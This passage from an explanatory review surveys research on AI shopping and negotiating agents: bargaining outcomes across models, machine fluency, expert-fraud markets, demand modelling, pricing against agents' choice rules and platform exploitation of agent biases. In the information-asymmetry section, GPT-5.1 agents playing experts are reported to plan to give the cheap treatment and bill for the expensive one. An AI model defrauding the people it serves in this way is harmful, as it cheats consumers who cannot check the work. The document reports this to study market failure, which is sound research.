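Liang and Xu found that a more capable model gets better terms when both agents come from the same developer. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the joint profit when it sold to GPT-5-mini and got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Capability predicted the terms less well when the agents came from different developers. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27% when it sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Against the other two developers' models, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. A user therefore can't assume that a generally capable agent will also bargain well, especially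 when the seller uses another company's model.

### Do users' instructions matter?

In Project Deal, asking the agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who requested this style got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. The prices users gave their agents seem to have mattered more than the tone they requested. But users chose their own style, so this comparison is less reliable than the comparison between models. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one user asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent stayed in character throughout.

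Another experiment, reported in Imas, Lee and Misra's *Agentic Interactions* (2025), found large differences between users. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to share. A price of $19,500, for example, gave the buyer $2,500 and the seller $1,500. Participants could test both sets of instructions as often as they liked and earned a bonus based on the average gain.

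The agents' deals varied at least as much as the deals people made when they bargained for themselves. Every user had the same goal, so differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results. If the instructions had made no difference either, deals would have varied between users only because of the model's randomness. According to *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation, the text of the instructions for 63%, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience for 17%.

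Differences between users therefore affected their agents' deals, but not always in the same direction as when people bargain in person. The gender gap in the agents' deals was the reverse of the gap in person, although the agents didn't know their users' gender. Someone who haggles well may instruct an agent poorly, and vice versa. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent "machine fluency". Differences in this ability complicate revealed preference, the inference of people's preferences from what they buy. If one user's agent pays $1,000 more than another's for the same car, the first user may have written worse instructions rather than valued the car more.

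Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat at odds with this one, but the two experiments measured different things. Project Deal compared aggressive instructions with all others, while Imas and colleagues compared entire strategies, including any target prices and rules for making concessions. The better model also made little difference in their experiment. Project Deal's short interviews left nearly every decision to the model, while a detailed strategy may leave fewer.

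Other studies suggest that instructions matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with over 120,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts the contestants had written. They found that an agent's warmth affected the outcome. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from every round of delay. Buyers took 71% of the joint profit when delay hurt the seller much more, and 40% when it hurt the buyer much more. A user could presumably tell an agent to act as though it had plenty of time, even if the user wanted the item quickly.

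### How long to keep bargaining

The agents in the supply-contract experiment agreed in 98.9% of the 2,160 negotiations and secured 95.4% of the profit the two sides could have made together. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while economic theory predicts 1.25. In theory, a shop that makes the first offer reveals its demand through that offer, and the supplier accepts at once. A supplier that goes first makes an offer that only a shop with high demand would accept, and a shop with low demand responds with a smaller order in round two. In practice, suppliers opened by proposing about 60 units, midway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither type of shop.

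Whether the extra rounds were a mistake depends on how much profit is lost to delay. If both sides' profits shrink by 10% with each round, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one. Liang and Xu set various rates of loss, some much higher than 10%, and under these the agents kept 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% in theory. But a round between two agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test. When delay reduces profit very little, extra rounds can be worthwhile. The most capable models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, and secured 98.9% of the possible profit before any reduction for delay, while the least capable took 2.75 rounds and secured 91.0%.

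Further bargaining is pointless once the seller has named a lowest price above the budget. Zhu and colleagues counted a negotiation as deadlocked if it reached the round limit without a deal or a refusal. This happened mostly to weaker buyers with small budgets. Qwen2.5-7B was the worst, and kept asking for a discount after the seller had clearly ruled one out. A deadlock harms the user less than exceeding the budget does, but the user still pays for the computing and gets no answer. The buyers in Magentic Marketplace tended instead to accept the first proposal, so agents are not all stubborn or all hasty.

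### Paying for advice the buyer can't check

Buyers of some services can't tell what they need, even after paying. A mechanic knows whether a car needs a major repair, but the owner may not, and the mechanic can profit from the owner's ignorance. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four consumers. Each consumer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and gains 10 if the expert solves it. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

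With a single round and no rules, consumers stayed out of the market unless the experts had instructions to maximise the two sides' total payoff. Staying out was the right choice, because experts without a stated objective charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and always planned to give the cheap one and bill for the expensive one. A consumer who entered would have paid 8 for a 50% chance of gaining 10, an average loss of 3. The market failed because prices were too high given the risk of fraud.

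The consumers did worse when a rule forced experts to charge for the treatment they had given. Experts then charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and about 7 for the expensive one, which earned them 2 and 1 respectively. A consumer who worked this out would expect to get the cheap treatment every time and gain 1 on average, less than the 1.6 from staying out, yet every consumer bought. Erlei and Meub conclude that the agents focused on the low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave the experts.

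Repeated rounds led more consumers to buy but didn't make them better buyers. Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down. When experts were instructed to maximise their own payoff, almost all consumers were buying from the fourth round onwards. When consumers could also recognise individual experts, the four of them earned about $55 in total, even though this ability should have helped them avoid the dishonest ones. They would have earned $102 by never buying. With experts who had no stated objective, the same ability raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184.

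Making experts liable for solving the problem led every consumer to enter the single-round market, where buying was then worth more than staying out. The consumers who lost money over 16 rounds were buying at low prices, so a spending limit would have done little for them, and their agents needed instead to recognise when it was better not to buy.

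## Modelling markets in which agents do the buying

To predict prices or market shares, economists need an assumption about how buyers choose. They usually assume a consumer with a stable utility function and a budget. When agents do the buying, economists could replace this consumer with a utility maximiser that has the user's tastes, a choice rule estimated for each language model, or the language model itself, run on simulated purchases.

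Two results from ACES show why it matters whether a market model treats the agent as a utility maximiser or uses its estimated weights. When one of eight identical listings was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved like a utility maximiser, although its estimated weights predict that it would usually miss the discount. The estimated weights fit better when a product moves from the bottom row to the top. They predict that the product's share of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases would rise from 10% to 27%, whereas a utility maximiser's choice would stay the same.

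If agents always bought the cheapest of several identical products, sellers would undercut one another until the price was close to cost. If agents instead followed the estimated weights, eight equally popular sellers could each charge about three and a half times cost.

### An agent with the user's tastes

Guo and colleagues take the first approach. In their model, a platform hosts two of three products and earns a commission on their sales. Without AI, shoppers compare only those two and give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. AI makes the third product available too. An AI assistant shows each shopper the two products with the highest true utility, while an AI agent picks the best one and the shopper only approves it. Sellers set prices knowing which system is in use.

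The assistant can make some shoppers worse off even though it ranks the products correctly and prices fall. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Product | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 | €71 | €70 |
| B | €80 | not hosted | €52 |
| C | €40 | €31 | €30 |

Without AI, the shopper compares A with C. A is worth 2.5 times as much and costs 2.3 times as much, so quality stands out, and the shopper buys A and gains €29. The assistant shows the best two products, A and B. A is worth 25% more than B but costs 35% more, so price stands out. The shopper buys B and gains €28, although A would have given them €30. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, although shoppers as a group can still gain.

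An agent that chooses directly avoids this mistake, but even a perfect agent can raise prices. When shoppers give too little weight to quality, the seller of a better product can't charge as much for it. An agent gives quality its full weight, so that seller can charge more if the newly available alternative is a poor substitute.

This approach can show what would happen if agents served their users well. It does not work as a forecast because the modelled agent knows exactly how much each shopper values quality and is unaffected by badges, position or sales language, and no such agent has appeared in the experiments.

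### What a seller should charge a known model

The second approach replaces the consumer with a rule, such as the logit model, estimated from a particular language model's choices. The rule predicts how sales respond to a change in price, rating or position, and a seller can use it to set prices.

Suppose price enters the rule as a logarithm with a coefficient of $-b$, and the product has a very small market share. Its sales are then proportional to $p^{-b}$, so a 1% price rise costs it about $b$% of its sales. If each unit costs $c$, profit is proportional to

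$$(p-c)\,p^{-b},\quad\text{which is highest at}\quad p^*=c\,\frac{b}{b-1}\quad\text{if } b>1 .$$

With a coefficient of $b = 1.6$, a stapler that costs $6 to supply should sell for $16. At $b\le 1$, profit keeps rising with price, so there is no finite best price.

A product with a larger share $s$ loses a smaller fraction of its buyers when its price rises, because fewer of its potential buyers are choosing something else. To account for this, the formula uses $b(1-s)$ in place of $b$.

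| Buyer | $b$ | Best price, tiny share | Price with eight equally popular sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, mock shop | about 1.6 | 2.7 × cost | 3.5 × cost |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mock shop | 2.19 | 1.8 × cost | 2.1 × cost |
| GPT-5.4, hotels | 7.02 | 1.17 × cost | 1.19 × cost |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, hotels | 0.40 | no finite best price | no finite best price |

*Calculated from the price coefficients of Allouah and colleagues and Kireyev.*

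These figures are illustrations, not price recommendations. The agents in both experiments had to buy something, whereas a real user can refuse. The coefficients also hold only for prices like those the researchers tried, so Qwen3 30B-A3B's weak response to hotel room prices between $45 and $1,650 doesn't imply that anyone would pay far more. If a seller now charges 1.5 times cost, raising its price to 2.7 times cost would be an increase of nearly 80%, and only about 3% of the random price changes in ACES were that large.

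A hotel's best price also depends on the shape of the agent's choice rule. A linear price term fits GPT-5.4's choices better than a logarithmic one, and it implies a fixed margin in dollars instead of a percentage. If the two rules respond equally to price at $250, the linear one gives a margin of about $36. A room that costs $100 to provide should then be priced at $136 under the linear rule, compared with $117 under the logarithmic one, and a room that costs $800 should be priced at $836 instead of $933. Neither shape fits Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma3 4B well. Price had little effect on their choices up to about $200 a night, but above that they were much less likely to book, so a hotel would want to price just below that level.

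A large price coefficient can reflect a strong dislike of high prices or less random choices. Sellers don't need to know which, because either way they lose more by raising prices. An agent that chooses more randomly harms users both by sometimes picking the wrong product and by giving every seller a reason to charge more.

When shoppers use several models, total demand is a weighted mixture:

$$P(\text{a shopper buys } j)=\sum_k \theta_k\,P_k(j),$$

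where $\theta_k$ is the share of shoppers who use model $k$ and $P_k(j)$ is how often that model buys product $j$. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano would book it equally often at $117. That is the best price for a hotel that serves only GPT-5.4, while the best price for Nano alone is $168. A hotel that can't tell the two apart should charge about $132, so people with the more price-sensitive agent pay extra because of the other agent's users.

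### Running the model itself

In the third approach, the researcher gives the actual model thousands of shopping tasks and counts what it buys, which requires no formula. This captures thresholds, position effects and other quirks that a simple rule misses.

Economists first used this method to imitate people, and it needs correction when used that way. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models answer a survey that asked customers to choose between delivery options. Adding the models' raw answers to a small set of human answers made the estimates of customers' preferences slightly worse. The estimates became much more accurate when the researchers used 10% of the human data to learn how the models' answers differed from people's. They also simulated a regional experiment in which an online shop changed its delivery options. After calibration on 10%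 of regions, the simulation predicted that the share of same-day deliveries would fall by 0.65 percentage points. The actual fall was 0.60 points.

When the buyer is an agent, a researcher can predict its choices without human data by running the same model in a simulation. But the simulation has to reproduce the agent's exact version, prompt, tools and shopping page. The results apply only to the situations the researcher has simulated, and they may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

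Cost also limits the use of real models as buyers once sellers start to adapt. Felipe Affonso's *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* runs each of its main market conditions 100 times, with 20,000 purchases per run. Affonso uses a formula instead of a real model, which would need 2 million queries per condition. Ning's cheaper compromise uses a real model to estimate what each seller would earn under different combinations of strategies, then calculates the sellers' best strategies from those estimates.

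A sensible market model can use all three. The estimated rule gives quick predictions, runs of the actual language model test those predictions where prices or pages are unfamiliar, and the user's own utility function measures how well the purchases served the user. Using the agent's estimated utility for that last step would count the agent's biases as the user's preferences.

### Many shoppers with the same taste

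In June 2026, Reusens and colleagues set out a research programme for markets in which agents do the buying. It has three parts, which cover how models choose, how well an agent reflects its user, and how agents' choices add up to market demand. They report no experiments of their own and leave sellers out. Their main warning about markets is that demand may become less varied when many people delegate their purchases to a few similar models.

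Suppose 10,000 travellers choose between a standard room and a better one that costs the hotel no more to provide. The extra amount they would pay for the better room is spread evenly between €0 and €60. If they choose for themselves, the hotel earns the most by charging a premium of €30. Half of them pay it, the hotel earns an extra €150,000, and the average gain across all travellers is €7.50.

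Now suppose the travellers all use one agent that values the better room at an extra €45 and chooses without noise. This is the value the Lisbon agent placed on 0.6 rating points. The agent books the better room for everyone if the premium is below €45 and for no one if it is above, so the hotel charges just under €45 and earns nearly three times as much. The better room is worth an extra €30 to the travellers on average, so they lose an average of about €15 each.

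Noise would make this sharp change in demand more gradual, and demand would also vary more if people used different models or told their agents what they liked. Reusens and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved like varied households after researchers gave them different occupations and incomes. But differences between simulated people help a real user only if the agent's simulated preferences match that user's tastes.

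When users' agents share a model, demand can also change overnight, because an update changes every agent at once. Economists usually expect tastes to drift as people change their minds at different times. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one washing machine lost about a quarter of the market with no change in its price or rating.

The pricing formula suggests that sellers should worry more about losing their place as the model's top choice than about changes in its price sensitivity. If an update moved the price coefficient from 1.6 to 2.19, a seller that kept its old price would earn about 12% less than it could by repricing. A product that stops being the top choice can lose far more, and cutting its price may not restore its position.

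### Platforms and sellers that learn the agent's habits

Sellers can learn an agent's habits by testing it on made-up pages, or just by watching their own sales. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how each shopping agent responds to price, ratings and position. The dashboards would help users choose an agent, but sellers could use them too.

Some sellers could also set a different price for each user. Alavi and Nozari point out that a seller with no information about individual buyers must set one price for the whole population. If three people value a pair of headphones at $100, $200 and $300, and the headphones cost nothing to make, the most profitable single price is $200. Two people buy, and the one who values the headphones at $300 gains $100. A seller that could infer the most each person would pay from their agent's messages would earn $600 instead of $400, because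 all three would buy at the full value they place on the headphones, and none would gain from the purchase.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* studies a market in which the platform and its sellers both adapt. Six sellers offer products of different quality at fixed prices. The platform decides how much weight to give quality and sellers' bids when ranking products, which product gets a badge, and whether to add a decoy. Sellers choose their bids and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the buying agent. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has paid well, and never communicate with each other.

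| Who adapts | Average quality minus price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; products ranked by quality | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

*Buyers' surplus in Affonso's simulation.*

Buyers lose 37.1%, compared with the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects simply added up. Affonso attributes the extra 19.7 points to the platform and sellers both exploiting the same biases. The sellers' tactics helped buyers as long as quality had at least a third of the weight in the ranking, but cut buyers' surplus by 69% when the ranking depended only on bids. Affonso argues that competition law would miss the harm because it normally requires evidence of an agreement or coordination.

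"Collusion" is an odd name for the result, since the sellers' profits also fell, from 0.326 to 0.256. The platform gained only 0.027.

### How much depends on position outweighing quality

The simulated agent scores each product as $0.15\times\text{quality}-0.30\times\text{price}$, plus bonuses for position, badges and tailored descriptions. On quality and price alone, the best product scores only 0.054 more than the worst, because better products also cost more. The first position adds 1.30, about 24 times that difference.

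This makes the agent a very poor shopper even without its biases. If every bonus were zero, it would choose almost at random, and by Affonso's numbers its user would get a surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 users get when the platform and sellers exploit the agent. The baseline of 0.303 is high because the platform puts the best product first and, judging by the figures, also gives it the badge, so the agent's biases lead it to that product.

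The 37.1% loss is therefore the difference between a platform that uses the agent's biases to help buyers and one that uses them to make money. It doesn't measure how much worse off buyers are than they would be with an unbiased agent. Affonso reports that the harm disappears when the agent has no biases, but that comparison uses a new baseline in which the unbiased agent already chooses almost at random. Removing this agent's position bias would stop the platform from misleading it through the ranking, but would also stop a good ranking from helping it. The platform could still mislead it with badges, and buyers lost 22.1% when badges were the only thing that biased the agent.

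Affonso defends the assumption with figures from ACES, where Claude Sonnet 4 bought from the top half of the page 77% of the time. But the researchers had shuffled the products, so good and bad ones appeared equally often in each half. The 77% therefore shows that position matters, but not that it matters more than quality. The ACES weights suggest that a clearly better-rated product would usually be chosen even from the bottom row, because a place in the top row was worth as much as 0.25 of a rating point for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

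In Affonso's other tests, buyers still lost 12.3% with all the biases set to an equal, moderate level, and 15.7% with three times the weight on quality. The second test is weaker than it sounds, because Affonso treats tripling the quality weight as equivalent to dividing the biases by three. Shrinking the biases doesn't change the randomness of the agent's choices, so the agent gets no better at telling good products from bad. First place would still be worth about eight times the gap between the best and worst products.

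The figure of 19.7 points has another problem. When only the platform adapts, sellers bid zero. The platform's only income is a share of the winning bid, so it earns zero whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. The 27% loss in that condition therefore can't come from learned exploitation, so there is no meaningful separate effect to compare with the joint one.

If an agent favours products near the top and a platform sells those positions, some users will get worse products than they would from a ranking by quality. The size of that loss is unknown for real agents. Researchers could estimate it by replacing the invented scoring rule with weights from ACES, or with the language models themselves.

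### Who gains from cheaper search

Peyman Shahidi and colleagues are more hopeful in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They argue that agents could greatly reduce the costs of finding trading partners, communicating and making contracts, the transaction costs that the economist Ronald Coase made central to the study of markets. They also expect new problems, such as congestion, and treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

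In the earlier coffee-machine example, cutting the cost of checking a shop from €2 to €0.02 lowered the average price paid from €110 to €101. That calculation held the shops' prices fixed. If most buyers searched this thoroughly, a shop charging €190 would sell almost nothing and have to cut its price, so buyers could gain even more. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) cites theoretical work in which cheaper search can still help buyers after sellers respond.

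This happens only if agents take advantage of easier search. In Magentic Marketplace, most models contacted only a few businesses, even though messages were free, and usually accepted the first proposal. Sellers can also make search harder again. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* lists obstacles already in use, including pages that block automated visitors and lawsuits against buying agents.

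The same paper simulates a market in which only some customers have an assistant and only some can escape a fee. Suppose 100 customers each pay a €10 fee, and assistants help 40 of them avoid it. If the seller recovers the lost €400 by raising everyone's price by €4, those 40 gain €6 each and the other 60 lose €4 each. The seller loses nothing, and the gain comes entirely from the other 60 customers. In practice, sellers may recover less. The paper cites evidence that when regulators ban a fee, sellers recover at most part of it through the visible price.

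### Training agents to be consistent

Developers could try to make agents easier to model by training them to choose consistently. Andrews proposes using revealed-preference tests for this. The developer generates budget problems, gives the model a fixed role, records its choices and calculates their CCEI. Training then penalises the model by $1-\text{CCEI}$, which is zero when the choices contain no measurable contradiction. The developer can describe the same problem in several ways, so that the model is also penalised when wording changes its choices. No human has to say which choices are correct. Andrews hasn't yet trained a model this way.

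Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, put consistency into the training data instead. They created 50,000 artificial consumers, each of whom divided a budget of 100 between three goods at 50 sets of prices. Their program drew each bundle at random and kept it only if it caused no GARP violation with that consumer's earlier ones. They then used these purchase histories to train Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts numerical series.

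The trained model predicted the choices of 154 people in an earlier experiment. Its errors were 31% smaller than the original model's for the next choice, and 17% to 18% smaller over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so training on consistent examples can help a model predict inconsistent people. Some of the gain may come from the model learning that purchases must fit the budget, since every artificial bundle cost exactly 100.

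Chronos-2 forecasts what people will buy but doesn't buy anything itself, so the result doesn't show that this training would make a buying agent consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev also warn that the penalty in Andrews's method could disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that CCEI is sensitive to how an experiment is designed.

Even if either method worked perfectly, it wouldn't make an agent faithful to its user. Andrews states that a model can pass every consistency test while pursuing an arbitrary objective.

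Consistency training could make an agent less faithful to its users if applied carelessly. For example, one user might always spend 80% of their money on the second of two goods, and another 80% on the first. With 100 to spend, an agent buys (20, 40) for the first user at prices (1, 2), and (40, 20) for the second at prices (2, 1). Both users get what they want. But these are the same two purchases as in the worked contradiction at the start, so pooling them would give a CCEI of 0.8. Training the agent to remove that contradiction would push it towards treating the two users alike.

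Andrews's fixed role avoids this error by testing consistency within one role at a time. It still wouldn't catch an agent that mixed up the two users and always gave each the other's favourite, because that agent would have a CCEI of 1 for both.
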